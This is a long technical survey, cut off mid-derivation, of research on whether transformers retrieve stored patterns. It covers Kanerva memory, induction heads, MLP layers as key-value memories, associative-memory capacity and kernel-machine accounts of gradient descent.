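Pentti Kanerva's sparse distributed memory, published in 1988, models how a brain might find the best match for a query. Each memory has a string of binary digits as its address, and so does each storage cell, whose address is fixed. To store a memory, the system writes it into every cell whose address differs from the memory's in at most a set number of digits. To recall one, it reads all the cells within the same distance of the query and takes a majority vote on each digit. A memory close to the query shares many cells with it, so it contributes many copies to the vote.

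Bricken and Pehlevan (2021), in *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory*, showed that the number of cells a query and a memory share falls roughly exponentially as the distance between them grows, much as attention weights do. The approximation needs queries and keys of length one, a sharpness β that suits the reading distance, and enough cells in the region where the memories lie. The approximation holds best for close matches. A memory more than twice the reading distance from the query shares no cells with it and contributes nothing, whereas a softmax still gives it a little weight. Kanerva's memory can also store something other than the address, such as "b" at the address of "a", so it handles separate keys and values more naturally than a Hopfield network does.

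Bricken and Pehlevan tested the match on translation models that normalise their queries and keys and learn β in training. The heads learned β values between 10 and 25. With addresses of 64 digits, each further digit of mismatch cuts a memory's weight by 27% to 54%. These β values lie between those that suit a Kanerva memory storing as many items as possible and those that suit one reading very noisy queries. The agreement is encouraging but loose, since those settings assume random memories and, as Bricken and Pehlevan note, trained representations are far from random. They also found that some value vectors receive very little weight but are long enough to dominate a head's output, so the best-matching item does not always determine the result.

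### Finding an earlier match and copying what followed

The clearest case of search inside a trained model is the induction head, which Elhage and colleagues described in small transformers in 2021. Suppose the prompt is "Maria Okafor joined in May. In June, Maria", with each name a single token. In an early layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it and copies that token's identity into the current position. The representation at "Okafor" then also includes the information that "Maria" came before it.

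In a later layer, the induction head forms a query from the final "Maria" and compares it with keys that carry these records of preceding tokens. The query matches the key at "Okafor", which records that "Maria" came before it. The head passes on the value from that position, which carries the identity of "Okafor", and this makes "Okafor" more likely as the next token. *Beyond Induction Heads* (2025) describes the same two steps for items followed by labels. The first layer merges each item with its label, and the second matches the item and copies the label.

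A search over whole representations would probably return the first "Maria", which is useless for predicting a surname. The early head changes the keys so that the search returns the word after it instead. Since the circuit needs only a repeated token, it also works on sequences unlike anything in the training data.

In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson and colleagues (2022) made a much broader claim, that these heads play a major role in in-context learning generally, including in large models. They found that induction heads appear suddenly, early in training, at the same time as a jump in the models' ability to use earlier text, and that removing the heads from small models destroys most of that ability. For large models with MLP layers, their evidence was mainly correlational. In those models they defined induction heads by the heads' behaviour on repeated sequences, because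 tracing the mechanism through the weights was too complicated.

Later studies find that copying from the prompt matters but differ on how many heads do it. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) describes a 2023 study by Bansal and colleagues, in which a model's total copying capacity fell almost in a straight line as they pruned heads, starting with the weakest copiers. This suggests that nearly all heads contribute to copying. *Full Attention Strikes Back* (2026) reports that only a small minority of heads in two Qwen3 models retrieve strongly from long prompts, almost all of them in the later half of the layers. Both findings can be right because the studies use different measures. Many heads may tend to boost whatever token they attend to, while few can locate a particular token far back in the prompt.

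Experiments that remove attention altogether give the strongest evidence. *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval* tested three hybrid models, which combine attention with layers that carry a running summary of fixed size. Disabling attention cut their accuracy at retrieving a detail from the prompt to 0%. Keeping 15% of the attention heads left retrieval nearly perfect and preserved 84% of performance on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The other heads may matter more in a transformer without summary layers.

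The contrast is milder when networks are trained on a pure retrieval task. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) trained small networks to recall the target for a cue after seeing 16 random cue–target pairs. The transformer reached 100% accuracy within 12 passes through the training data. Mamba, a recent design that keeps a running summary, reached 97.8% after 30 passes. An LSTM, an older design of that kind, stayed at chance. Attention is very good at this kind of recall, but Mamba came close without keeping a list of keys to compare.

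### What a head can search for

Zihao Li, Yuan Cao and colleagues proved in *One-Layer Transformer Provably Learns One-Nearest Neighbor In Context* (2024) that a single softmax attention layer can learn the nearest-neighbour rule through ordinary gradient descent. Given a prompt with labelled points and one unlabelled point, the trained layer gives the unlabelled point the label of its closest neighbour. This is the best formal result for the view that attention searches by similarity, because the weights are learned rather than set by hand. The proof covers only a single layer trained on this task, so it does not show how often language models learn nearest-neighbour search.

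In *Transformers as Measure-Theoretic Associative Memory*, Kawata and Suzuki (2026) extend such guarantees to whole documents. Their prompt mixes the tokens of several documents, and the model must find the document the query indicates and predict a number from its contents. They prove that a shallow transformer can learn both steps, assuming that the vectors marking any two documents are at least 90 degrees apart, which makes the documents easy to distinguish.

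Comparing a query with keys lets a transformer look up an entry in the prompt with a narrow residual stream. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) considers a prompt containing a table of 2ᵐ entries, any of which the model may need to return. One attention head can return the right entry with a residual stream of m + 2 dimensions, or 22 for about a million entries. If every head had to weight all tokens equally, the required width would grow almost in proportion to the number of entries, because the model would have to summarise the whole table before it could use the query.

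*Quality over Quantity in Attention Layers* (Amsel, Yehudai and Bruna, 2025) identifies a search that is hard for the narrow heads of ordinary transformers. The head receives a query point and several points on a sphere in D dimensions, and must return the point nearest to the query. A head whose queries and keys also have D dimensions can do this almost trivially. It leaves the vectors unchanged, and because they all have length one, a sharp softmax picks out the nearest point.

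Adding more heads cannot make up for each head having only r dimensions, even when there are just two points to choose from. The number of heads a single layer needs to bring the squared error below a small constant divided by D grows exponentially with the missing dimensions. For a 4,096-dimensional representation and 128-dimensional heads, the bound is on the order of 2 to the power 3,322. The proof covers any rule that sets the weights from the query and an r-dimensional projection of the points, so replacing softmax with another such rule would not help. In experiments with standard multi-layer transformers, wide heads also learned the task easily, while narrow ones struggled.

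A result from the following year seems to contradict this. In *Separate and Amplify*, Maselko (2026) trained transformers on a recall task and found that heads with fewer than ten dimensions could retrieve perfectly, even from sequences longer than those in training. He also showed by construction that a head with two or more dimensions can distinguish about as many items as the numerical precision of its inputs allows.

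The two results concern different tasks. Amsel and colleagues scatter their points at random over the whole sphere, so which point is nearest depends on all D dimensions, and any narrow projection loses information needed for the answer. In Maselko's task, the model has to recognise the right item, and training can adjust where each item's vector lies. In a newer version of the paper, Maselko describes how the model first spreads out the items' vectors so that a minimum angle separates them, then projects that arrangement into the head, and finally lengthens the vectors until the softmax gives almost all its weight to one key.

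In two dimensions, for example, 1,000 keys can be placed at equal steps around a circle, with each query pointing straight at its matching key. Each query's cosine with the neighbouring keys is then only 0.00002 lower than its cosine with the right key. The right key still gets 90% of the weight if queries and keys are each about 455 long, because the length magnifies the gap. This arrangement can retrieve any one of the 1,000 items, but it cannot solve the problem that Amsel and colleagues set, which is to determine which of two arbitrary 4,096-dimensional vectors is closer to a third.

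Adding layers reduces the gap further. Amsel and colleagues show that a second, nonlinear layer lets narrow heads approximate their target for short sequences, but they conjecture that long sequences need wide heads at any depth. *Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2025) gives a two-layer construction that returns the value for a matching key, and its width grows only logarithmically with the number of key-value pairs.

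What narrow heads can do in principle may differ from what ordinary training gets out of them. Tokui, Yamaguchi and Kobayashi (2026), in *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval*, trained models that differed only in how they divided the same attention budget among heads. The retrieval scores are averages over 13 tasks and prompts of 4,000 to 256,000 tokens, and the larger models had some additional fine-tuning:

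| Dimensions per head | Retrieval, 0.6 billion parameters | Retrieval, 3 billion parameters | Short tasks, 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 31.3 | 48.3 | 49.7 |
| 256 | 35.5 | 51.8 | 48.6 |
| 512 | 41.2 | 58.5 | 50.5 |

Wider attention heads improved retrieval at both model sizes but made little difference on short tasks. The smaller models' scores varied by about 4 to 8 points between runs, and there was only one larger model of each kind, so the ranking is more reliable than the exact gaps. Widening only the queries and keys helped, but widening only the values did not, which is consistent with finding the right position being the harder part of retrieval.

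Tokui and colleagues then froze all the attention matrices of the smaller models during the training on long prompts. Models with 512-dimensional heads still gained 7.4 points from that training, while those with 128-dimensional heads gained nothing. The improvement must have come mostly from the embeddings and MLP layers, which shape the vectors the heads receive. That fits Maselko's account, in which much of retrieval happens before the head compares anything.

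### Swapping keys and values between prompts

In January 2026, Dinh and colleagues tested the search view directly in seven language models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. They started from a theory of human memory, the encoding specificity principle, which holds that people recall something best when the cues present at recall match those present when they learned it. They propose that in a transformer, queries carry the cues, keys index the memories, and values hold the content.

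In their first experiment, they paired factual prompts with counterfactual prompts that had the same number of tokens but called for a different answer. While a model processed the factual prompt, they replaced its keys, its values or both with those from the counterfactual one.

| Replaced | Result |
|---|---|
| Values only | The model gave the other prompt's answer in 50% to 90% of cases, depending on the model |
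| Keys only | The model gave the right factual answer in about 30% to 40% of cases |
| Keys and values | The model gave the other prompt's answer in 100% of cases |

Dinh and colleagues compare the second case to forgetting, where the content is still there but the search fails to reach it. The second case is the most informative of the three, because replacing keys would do nothing if heads weighted every token equally. The perfect score in the third case is much weaker evidence. A model given both the keys and the values of another prompt is in effect reading that prompt, so almost any account of attention would predict the other prompt's answer. The first case shows that values carry content, which people who reject the search view also accept.

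In the second experiment, Dinh and colleagues tested which words serve as cues. They took 512-token passages from well-known books that a model could continue word for word for another 40 tokens. In a few selected heads, they set the keys of characteristic words such as "Alice" or "dormouse" to zero, and compared the effect with that of zeroing the keys of the same number of randomly chosen words. The characteristic words mattered more for recall than the random ones in five of the seven models, the exceptions being the two Llama 2 models. For OLMo 2, one of the five, they used a different test and zeroed the keys in every head of every layer.

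Zeroing a word's key doesn't stop the model from attending to the word, although Dinh and colleagues treat it as if it did. A key of zero produces a score of zero, and the softmax still gives that score some weight. If most other scores are negative, the word can even receive more attention than before. The experiment shows that the keys of distinctive words matter for recall, but not that the model had stopped finding those words. The continuation that the model recites also isn't in the prompt, so a search of the prompt can supply only the cue for it.

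### What the view's holders concede

Attention matches a single update of a Hopfield network, after which the transformer moves on to new keys and values in the next layer. One update is enough to retrieve the right pattern if it is well separated from the others, but Ramsauer and colleagues found that most trained heads blend several patterns. *Hopfield-Fenchel-Young Networks* (2024), which develops the theory further, also notes that softmax retrieval is only approximate and can produce a mixture of memories. It proposes replacing the softmax with functions that allow exact retrieval.

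Stacking layers also causes difficulty for Kanerva's memory. Its addresses and contents are known before anything is stored, while a transformer has to learn what its higher layers should use as keys and values. Bricken and Pehlevan call this an important difference that remains to be reconciled.

What a query retrieves also depends on the rest of the prompt. Choraria and colleagues point out that most models of associative memory treat the query as the only input to retrieval, although a language model can answer the same question differently depending on what precedes it. In their model, a memory's score is its similarity to the query plus a bias from the context. They report that Llama 3 8B behaves roughly this way when it learns from examples, with the examples first narrowing the range of relevant memories and the query then selecting among them. If so, retrieval involves at least two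 stages, and only the second resembles a search for the query's neighbours.

Finally, the match with a Hopfield network is exact only for a single head that leaves its vectors unchanged. Ramsauer and colleagues extend it to real heads by allowing one learned matrix for queries and another for keys. They first compute the values by transforming the keys again, then replace that step with a separate value matrix to get an actual transformer. Because queries and keys come from different matrices, a high score doesn't require the two tokens to be alike.

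## The view that the weights hold patterns which inputs look up

The second view holds that knowledge missing from the prompt is stored in the weights, chiefly in the MLP layers. *Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory* (2025) describes attention as a short-term memory of the context and the MLP layers as a persistent, long-term memory. According to *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022), Vaswani and colleagues pointed out when they introduced the transformer that an MLP layer can be read as a key-value memory.

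### One key and one value per neuron

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, turned this reading into something one can test. They write the layer, leaving out its constants, as a sum over its m neurons:

MLP(x) = f(x·k₁)v₁ + f(x·k₂)v₂ + … + f(x·kₘ)vₘ

A neuron's input weights form its key k, and its output weights form its value v. The layer takes the dot product of the representation x with each key and applies the activation function f, which in the original transformer sets negative numbers to zero. The result is the strength of the match. The layer multiplies each value by the strength of its match and adds the results to the residual stream.

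Geva and colleagues examined a 16-layer model with 4,096 neurons per layer, trained on Wikipedia text. They sampled ten keys from each layer and collected the 25 pieces of training text that activated each key most. Graduate students then looked for patterns in these texts and found at least one for every key, and 3.6 on average. The patterns covered 65% to 80% of the texts. In the lower layers, most patterns concerned wording, such as text ending in "substitutes". In the upper layers, more of them concerned topics, such as television shows. One key in the fifth layer responded mainly to text ending in "press", whether it meant pressing a button or news reporters, but two of its 25 texts ended in "switched".

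A pattern counted if it appeared in only three of the 25 texts, which is a low bar. The 25 strongest matches in a collection of over 100 million tokens also reveal little about the weaker activations that make up most of a neuron's activity.

To interpret the values, Geva and colleagues took the dot product of each value with every token's output vector and noted which token scored highest. They compared that token with the one that followed the text that most activated the value's key. In the first ten layers, the two tokens almost never matched. In the layers above, the match rate rose to 3.5%, compared with 0.0004% for a random guess. Keys and values in the upper layers are therefore clearly related, though the two tokens still usually differed.

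A single entry also rarely determines a layer's output. A typical input activated 10% to 50% of the neurons, or roughly 400 to 2,000 per layer. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's top token differed from the top token of every individual value. When the layer's top token did match that of some value, the next token was a common word such as "the" or "of" 60% of the time. Geva and colleagues suggest that individual neurons may cache very common patterns, while other predictions need many neurons together.

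### Why an MLP layer doesn't pick the nearest key

An MLP layer weights each key by its own score alone, whereas the softmax in attention makes each key's weight depend on the other keys' scores too. The MLP layer is therefore closer to a search that returns every item above a threshold, and possibly none, than to one that finds the nearest item.

In *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) kept only the ten largest activations in a middle layer and set the rest to zero, much as a search engine returns its ten best results. This reproduced 16% of the variance in the layer's output in Google's Gemma 2 2B, which has 9,216 neurons per layer, and 24% in Llama 3.1 8B. A nearest-neighbour search over the keys, as in *LARQL*, would therefore need many more than ten matches to recover what the layer adds to the stream.

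Most current models use gated MLP layers, in which each neuron has two sets of input weights, g and k, and multiplies two matches:

strength of the neuron = (g·x) × Swish(k·x)

Swish is a smooth function that stays near zero for negative inputs. *MemoryLLM* (2026) treats one factor as the match with the key and the other as a gate that amplifies or suppresses it. But the product no longer measures similarity to any one vector. If g and k are at right angles, an input identical to either of them gives a strength of zero, because the other factor is zero, while an input halfway between them activates the neuron. The match with the key can also be negative, and the neuron then subtracts its value from the stream.

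MLP keys also differ from attention keys in that training sets them directly, whereas an attention key comes from a token in the prompt. Nothing requires an MLP key to equal any representation the model has ever produced, so a phrase like "ends in *press*" is a researcher's summary of what activates the key. *MemoryLLM* identifies two weaknesses of such summaries: the vectors that the keys respond to shift with context and are hard to interpret on their own, and finding the patterns requires laborious searches through training text.

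### Storing many pairs in one matrix

The theory of associative memory offers another way for weights to hold patterns, in which no neuron has to correspond to an entry. To store a key k and a value v, one multiplies every entry of v by every entry of k. The resulting grid of numbers is their outer product, written vkᵀ. Adding the grids for all pairs gives a single matrix W, and multiplying W by a query q gives

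Wq = (k₁·q)v₁ + (k₂·q)v₂ + …

This is attention without the softmax. If the stored keys have length one and are at right angles to each other, querying with one of them returns exactly its value, as *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model* (2020) explains when it applies the idea to image generators. If the keys overlap, the other keys' values get mixed into the result.

Suppose the key for "France" is (1, 0) and the key for "Italy" is (0.6, 0.8), so their dot product is 0.6. The value for "Paris" is (1, 0) and the value for "Rome" is (0, 1). The matrix that stores both pairs has the rows (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). Multiplying it by the key for "France" gives (1, 0.6), which is "Paris" plus 0.6 of "Rome". This matches neither stored value, but the model only has to choose a token, and "Paris" scores 1 while "Rome" scores 0.6.

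With only these two pairs, the memory always gives the value attached to the nearer key. With a third pair, this can fail. Suppose the key for "Lazio", the Italian region around Rome, is (0.6, −0.8) and its value is "Rome". "France" now scores 1 for "Paris" and 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 for "Rome". The memory gives the wrong capital even though the query is identical to a stored key, because it adds up contributions from all pairs and two moderate matches outweigh a perfect one.

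A nonlinear step can fix this. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, construct an MLP layer that approximates the same sum with each overlap raised to a power. Squaring the overlaps gives "Rome" a score of 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72, so "Paris" again has the highest score. Cubing them lowers the score for "Rome" to 0.43. Higher powers bring the memory closer to nearest-neighbour search, much as the exponential does in attention.

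Teuvo Kohonen's classic remedy was to choose the matrix that minimises the total error. For France and Italy alone, the matrix with rows (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25) returns both capitals exactly. The −0.75 cancels the overlap with "Italy", so the row that produces "Paris" depends on both pairs and no longer equals the key for "France".

One also generally can't recover the stored pairs from a matrix. Storing (1, 0) and (0, 1) with themselves as values gives the identity matrix. Storing (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6) in the same way gives the same matrix, although the two lists share no items.

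Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023), in *Birth of a Transformer*, explain why ordinary training might produce such memories. Suppose the input and output vectors of all tokens stay fixed and training adjusts only the matrix between them. When one token follows another in the training text, a training step adds the outer product of the second token's output vector with the first token's input vector. It subtracts similar products for the tokens the model wrongly expected. The trained matrix is its random starting point plus a weighted sum of outer products. In a real model the token vectors change too, so the result doesn't hold exactly.

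Bietti and colleagues also point out that a linear memory, given the sum of two keys, returns the sum of its outputs for each, so it can't attach a new value to a combination such as "hot dog". It can still answer a question when the answer is linked to both parts. In one construction by Nichani and colleagues, "France" returns everything associated with France and "capital" returns every capital, but only "Paris" receives a contribution from both.

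### How much fits

Overlapping keys give the memory its capacity. Nichani and colleagues proved the following results, which omit constants and logarithmic factors. The last column uses the dimensions of Llama 3.1 8B to give a sense of scale, and is not an estimate of what that model stores.

| Memory | Pairs it can store | With d = 4,096 and m = 14,336 |
|---|---|---|
| d × d matrix, keys at right angles | d | 4,096 |
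| d × d matrix, random keys and values | d² | 17 million |
| MLP layer with m neurons, random keys and values | m × d | 59 million |

The gain comes from multiplying two small overlaps. Two random keys typically overlap by about 1/√d, as random feature directions do, and so do two random values. Each unrelated pair therefore changes the score of a given answer by only about 1/d, with a random sign, and N pairs together change it by about √N/d. For 100,000 pairs in 4,096 dimensions that is 0.08, compared with 1 for the right answer. The d² result assumes that no two keys share a value. If many do, as "Italy" and "Lazio" did, the second small factor disappears and the capacity can fall to about d.

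Nichani and colleagues trained both kinds of memory and found that the number of parameters needed to store N pairs grew in proportion to N log N, close to the theoretical minimum. They also trained one-layer transformers to recall facts about a subject and a relation hidden among irrelevant tokens. The number of facts these models could store grew linearly with their total number of parameters, and they could store the facts in the attention matrices instead of the MLP layer. The claim that large models store facts in their MLP layers is therefore empirical, since the architecture doesn't require it. *Learning to Recall with Transformers Beyond Orthogonal Embeddings* (2026) found that gradient descent can reach near-optimal capacity in a one-layer transformer.

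A memory with separate entries needs far more parameters to store the same facts. Huang, Nichani and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers*, built one by hand, with token vectors at right angles to one another and three neurons for every combination of a subject and an answer. With 1,000 subjects, 1,000 answers and ten relations, it uses three million neurons to store 10,000 facts. They note that overlapping vectors would reduce the number of parameters almost to the number of facts.

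In *MLPs are Hebbians*, Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026) make the same criticism of the idea that individual neurons store facts: it leads to lower capacity than researchers observe in trained language models. Their own gated MLP stores F facts with on the order of F log F parameters when keys and values are spread evenly, and needs more when they cluster. MLPs trained by gradient descent needed 6 to 10 times fewer parameters than their best construction, so the theory explains how the parameter count grows with the number of facts better than it explains how trained networks store facts so densely.

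Garcia and colleagues also measured the margin, the gap between the score of the right answer and that of its closest rival (0.4 for "France" in the two-pair example). Any positive margin is enough if the query exactly matches a stored key. But in a transformer the query comes from attention, which mixes in traces of other tokens. When Garcia and colleagues inserted a fact-storing MLP into a transformer block, accuracy stayed low until the smallest margin was well above zero. So the layer has to give the same answer for inputs that differ somewhat from the stored key, which a lookup by exact address would not do.

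One of their theorems seems at first to settle the matter in favour of retrieval. It rewrites any gated MLP layer exactly as a kernel memory over F examples x₁ to x_F:

MLP(z) = [y₁K(x₁, z) + … + y_F K(x_F, z)] / F

Here yᵢ is the layer's own output for xᵢ, and the kernel K compares the neurons' activations on two inputs, correcting for how those activations vary together. The identity holds for any set of inputs varied enough for this correction to exist, including random vectors that never occurred in training. It therefore shows that the layer has the form of a memory, but not which items, if any, the layer stores.

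### Sharing units instead of assigning them

The gains and losses from giving up separate entries are easiest to see in a memory small enough to test item by item. *Neural Computation Without Slots* (Bhandarkar and McClelland, 2025) compares two versions of the modern Hopfield network with the same number of weights. The first has 100 memory units and writes each pattern into one of them, replacing what was there. The second has 2,000 units with sparser connections and writes each pattern into 50 of them, moving each unit's weights only 30% of the way towards the new pattern.

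Both networks received 4,000 random patterns, one after another. In the shared version, each unit took part in storing 100 patterns on average. The version with one unit per memory recalled the newest pattern perfectly, but lost a pattern altogether once another overwrote its unit. In the shared version, patterns faded gradually because each later write to a unit left 70% of its earlier content. This version recalled the newest patterns slightly less well, but was reliably better at distinguishing a stored pattern from new ones once about 16 more had arrived. Neither network kept any detectable trace of the first 3,000 patterns.

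Sharing units works less well when the items are alike. The shared version did worse than the version with separate units when the average similarity between patterns was 0.49, about equally well at 0.28, and better at 0.17. Bhandarkar and McClelland designed their network as a model of biological memory, with a simple local learning rule, so these figures don't transfer to language models. But the network does show that a system can retrieve individual items when no unit belongs to any one of them.

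### Facts in the arrangement of the vectors

All these constructions treat the token vectors as arbitrary labels and put the associations in the weights between them. Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, found that small trained models often do something else. They trained transformers to memorise every link between neighbouring nodes in a graph where many separate paths lead outwards from one central node. The model was then given the last node of a path and had to name the first node after the centre.

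A lookup table could answer only by stepping back along the path, which would take up to ten lookups in a row. Noroozizadeh and colleagues argue that learning such a chain without feedback on the intermediate steps should take time that grows exponentially with its length. Yet after training on 75% of the paths, the models reached up to 100% accuracy on the rest, in graphs of up to 50,000 nodes.

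The reason appears to be that training had moved the vectors of nodes on the same path close together, including nodes that never occurred together in the data. The last node's vector was already closer to the first node of its own path than to those of other paths, so one comparison could replace the chain. This arrangement emerged even when the models learned only single links. On small graphs, the same architectures learned a lookup table when the researchers froze the token vectors, so lack of room for a table doesn't explain the arrangement. In wide models, a table formed within two training steps, while the geometric arrangement took about a hundred.

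These experiments count against the lookup table but give similarity a larger role. The model uses closeness between vectors, and some of that closeness reflects relations it inferred from many separate facts. Such a memory is approximate and may contain false links. The evidence so far comes from artificial graphs, and geometry may capture less about facts that follow no larger pattern, such as the capitals of countries.

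### What readable units show

If neurons were entries in a store, one might expect people to be able to read them. Ye and colleagues tested this by scoring MLP neurons on the same benchmark as sparse autoencoders, and added an untrained network with random weights for comparison. These are the scores for a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B:

| Measure | MLP neurons | Sparse autoencoder | Untrained network |
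|---|---|---|---|
| How well a written description predicts when a unit is active | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| How well a few units reveal a known property of the text | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Splitting of one simple concept over several units (lower is better) | 0.000 | 0.087 | 0.007 |
| Separation of two properties that tend to occur together | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| How often an edit changes the intended attribute of an entity | 0.012 | 0.002 | not tested |

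The autoencoder was somewhat better on descriptions and the neurons were better at keeping a concept in one place, but most differences were small compared with the variation between runs and settings. Ye and colleagues conclude that autoencoders offer little advantage over reading the neurons directly.

The last column matters more for the question of storage. The untrained network has learned nothing, yet descriptions of its units work almost as well as descriptions of the trained neurons. Text is full of regularities, and even a random key will respond more to some words than to others, so a predictable trigger is weak evidence that training put a pattern there. The bottom row is another reason for caution, because editing the units that seemed to represent an attribute, such as the continent a country is in, changed that attribute at most about 1% of the time. Editing carefully chosen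 neurons can work much better, as Arora and colleagues showed by suppressing their "Texas" group.

One of the researchers also judged 50 units of each kind without knowing where they came from. No clear pattern showed in 36 of the MLP neurons and 35 of the autoencoder's features. By contrast, Geva and colleagues' annotators found a pattern for every key, though they could list several patterns per key and count one that appeared in only three texts.

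Ye and colleagues then compared the neurons' values with the features of a transcoder, a sparse network trained to imitate the MLP layer. Only 527 of the 9,216 values had a close match among the transcoder's 16,384 features, with a cosine above 0.9, while 41% of the values and 66% of the features had no match above 0.3. The two methods score about equally well for readability but give largely different lists of what the layer contains. The transcoder may have split the neurons' functions into simpler parts, or it may have learned features that the model doesn't use.

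A network can store patterns even when its individual units are unreadable. In Bhandarkar and McClelland's shared memory, the weights of a single unit blend fragments of many patterns. Looking at that unit alone would not reveal any of them, but the network as a whole can still recall the recent ones.

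## The view that a trained network compares each input with its training examples

The third view holds that a network's output for a new input is a sum over its training examples, weighted by how similar each one is to the input. Those examples certainly exist, so the view doesn't depend on a guess about which patterns the weights hold. For a single linear layer the view is exactly true, and the proof takes a few lines.

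### One layer as a sum over its training inputs

A linear layer multiplies its input x by a matrix W. At each training step, the layer receives an input x₁ and produces an output. The training algorithm then calculates an error signal e₁, a vector that gives the direction and size of the correction to that output. Gradient descent adds the outer product of the two, e₁x₁ᵀ, to the matrix. After T steps, a layer that began with the matrix W₀ has

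W = W₀ + e₁x₁ᵀ + e₂x₂ᵀ + … + e_T x_Tᵀ

Multiplying this by a new input x gives

Wx = W₀x + (x₁·x)e₁ + (x₂·x)e₂ + … + (x_T·x)e_T

The trained layer's output is the untrained layer's output plus the sum of all past error signals, each weighted by the dot product of its training input with the new input. The layer therefore has the same form as the matrix memories described earlier, with training inputs as keys and error signals as values. *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* traces this result to 1964 work on the perceptron, an early neural network.

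Suppose a layer with a single output has taken two training steps, with inputs (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) and error signals 2 and −1. For the new input (1, 0), the dot products with the two training inputs are 1 and 0.6, so the output is 2 × 1 − 1 × 0.6 = 1.4 above its starting value. The layer's weights have changed by 2 × (1, 0) − (0.6, 0.8) = (1.4, −0.8), and the dot product of that change with (1, 0) is also 1.4.

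The sum behaves differently from a nearest-neighbour search. Its values are corrections rather than answers, so an example that the layer already handled perfectly contributes nothing, however close it is to the new input. Contributions can also cancel. The input (0.8, 1.4) overlaps with both training inputs, but they contribute 1.6 and −1.6, so the output stays at its starting value. The sum also does not pull an answer towards that of the closest example. A layer that starts at zero and learns to triple its input from the examples 1 and 2 will give 300 for an input of 100, whereas a nearest-neighbour rule would give 6, the answer for 2.

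In *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited*, Kazuki Irie, Róbert Csordás and Jürgen Schmidhuber tested how informative the weights in this sum are. They trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits and recorded all 384,000 inputs that each layer received. For each test image, they added up its dot products with the training inputs for each digit. When the network was right, the digit with the highest total matched its answer 75% of the time in the first layer and 85% in the last. When the network was wrong, the digit with the highest total still matched its answer 50% to 60% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. The single best match was less reliable. For one correctly recognised image of a 6, some training images of a 0 scored at least as high as the best 6s.

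They also trained a small recurrent language model on Wikipedia text and gave it a sentence about a warship that began "Her principal role". The three highest-scoring training passages were all about warships and had a similar structure (for example, "Her main battery guns"). A passage with the same structure but about a singer ("Her first hit song") was not among the top matches. These examples are suggestive, but the method requires recording every layer's inputs during training, so nobody can apply it to a model that is already trained.

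In a deep network, the recorded inputs are also less comparable than they look, because a later layer receives its inputs from earlier layers, which change throughout training. The layer's keys therefore come from thousands of past versions of the network, while the query comes from the finished one. Early in training, an image may have produced a key very different from the query it produces in the finished network.

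### The path-kernel theorem

Pedro Domingos extended the idea to whole networks in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine* (2020). A kernel machine scores how similar the new input is to each of N training examples, multiplies each score by a coefficient, and adds a constant:

f(x) = a₁K(x, x₁) + … + a_N K(x, x_N) + b

Domingos defines similarity through gradients. The gradient ∇f(x) lists, for every weight in the network, how much a small change in that weight would change the output for x. If two inputs have gradients with a large dot product, a training step that changes the output for one will also change it for the other. The path kernel adds up these dot products over the whole of training, from time 0 to time T:

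K(x, x′) = ∫₀ᵀ ∇f(x)·∇f(x′) dt

In the proof, every example xᵢ moves the weights along its own gradient at each moment of training, in proportion to the current error on that example. This changes the output for x by the error times ∇f(x)·∇f(xᵢ). Adding up these changes over all examples and moments gives the total change since the start. In the theorem, b is the untrained network's output for x, and aᵢ is the average error on example i, weighted by how similar x and xᵢ were at each moment. For a linear layer with one output, ∇f(x) is just x, and the theorem reduces to the dual form.

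The theorem assumes a smooth model, a smooth loss (the measure of error that training reduces) and a learning rate close to zero, so that the weights follow a continuous path. Real training takes larger steps, each on a small random batch of examples. *Can neural networks extrapolate?* (Courtois, Morel and Arias, 2022) derives a version for finite steps, with an approximation error that grows with the sum of the squared learning rates. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (Guo, He and Morel, 2026) extends the theorem to random batches and to Adam, an optimiser that rescales each weight's update separately. This result describes the average output over random choices of batch, again with a small approximation error.

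### Objections and repairs

Domingos concludes that deep networks are approximately equivalent to a method that "simply memorizes the data" and predicts from it by similarity. The most serious objection is that the coefficients and b in his theorem depend on the new input, as he acknowledges, whereas the coefficients in an ordinary kernel machine are fixed once training ends. Courtois and colleagues call this dependence "difficult to interpret". If the coefficients could be anything, the formula would fit any function f, because setting a₁(x) to f(x)/K(x, x₁) makes a₁(x)K(x, x₁) equal f(x). Domingos's coefficients do come from the training run, but the formula alone doesn't show that the similarity scores determine the answer.

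There are two repairs. Courtois and colleagues point out that the rate at which the output changes is exactly a kernel machine at every moment of training, even though the final output is not. *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models* (Bell, Geyer and colleagues, 2023) treats the trained network as a collection of kernel machines, one for each training step. It proves that the collection reduces to a single machine with fixed coefficients if the network is a classifier trained with cross-entropy, the usual loss for language models too, and gave the same output for every input before training. This equivalence is exact for training steps of any size, and the paper calculates it for small image classifiers.

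A drawback of the second repair is that the kernel has to treat a training example and an identical test input differently, because it measures their gradients at different points within each step. The error also remains in the formula, because Bell and colleagues take the output to be a log-probability, whose gradient shrinks as the network becomes confident of the right answer. How badly the network was doing on an example therefore affects how "similar" that example is to everything else.

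A second objection is that nobody can say which inputs are similar without the whole training run. Consider a model that computes f(x) = u(w·x), where u is a number and w a vector. The dot product of its gradients for two inputs is

∇f(x)·∇f(x′) = (w·x)(w·x′) + u²(x·x′)

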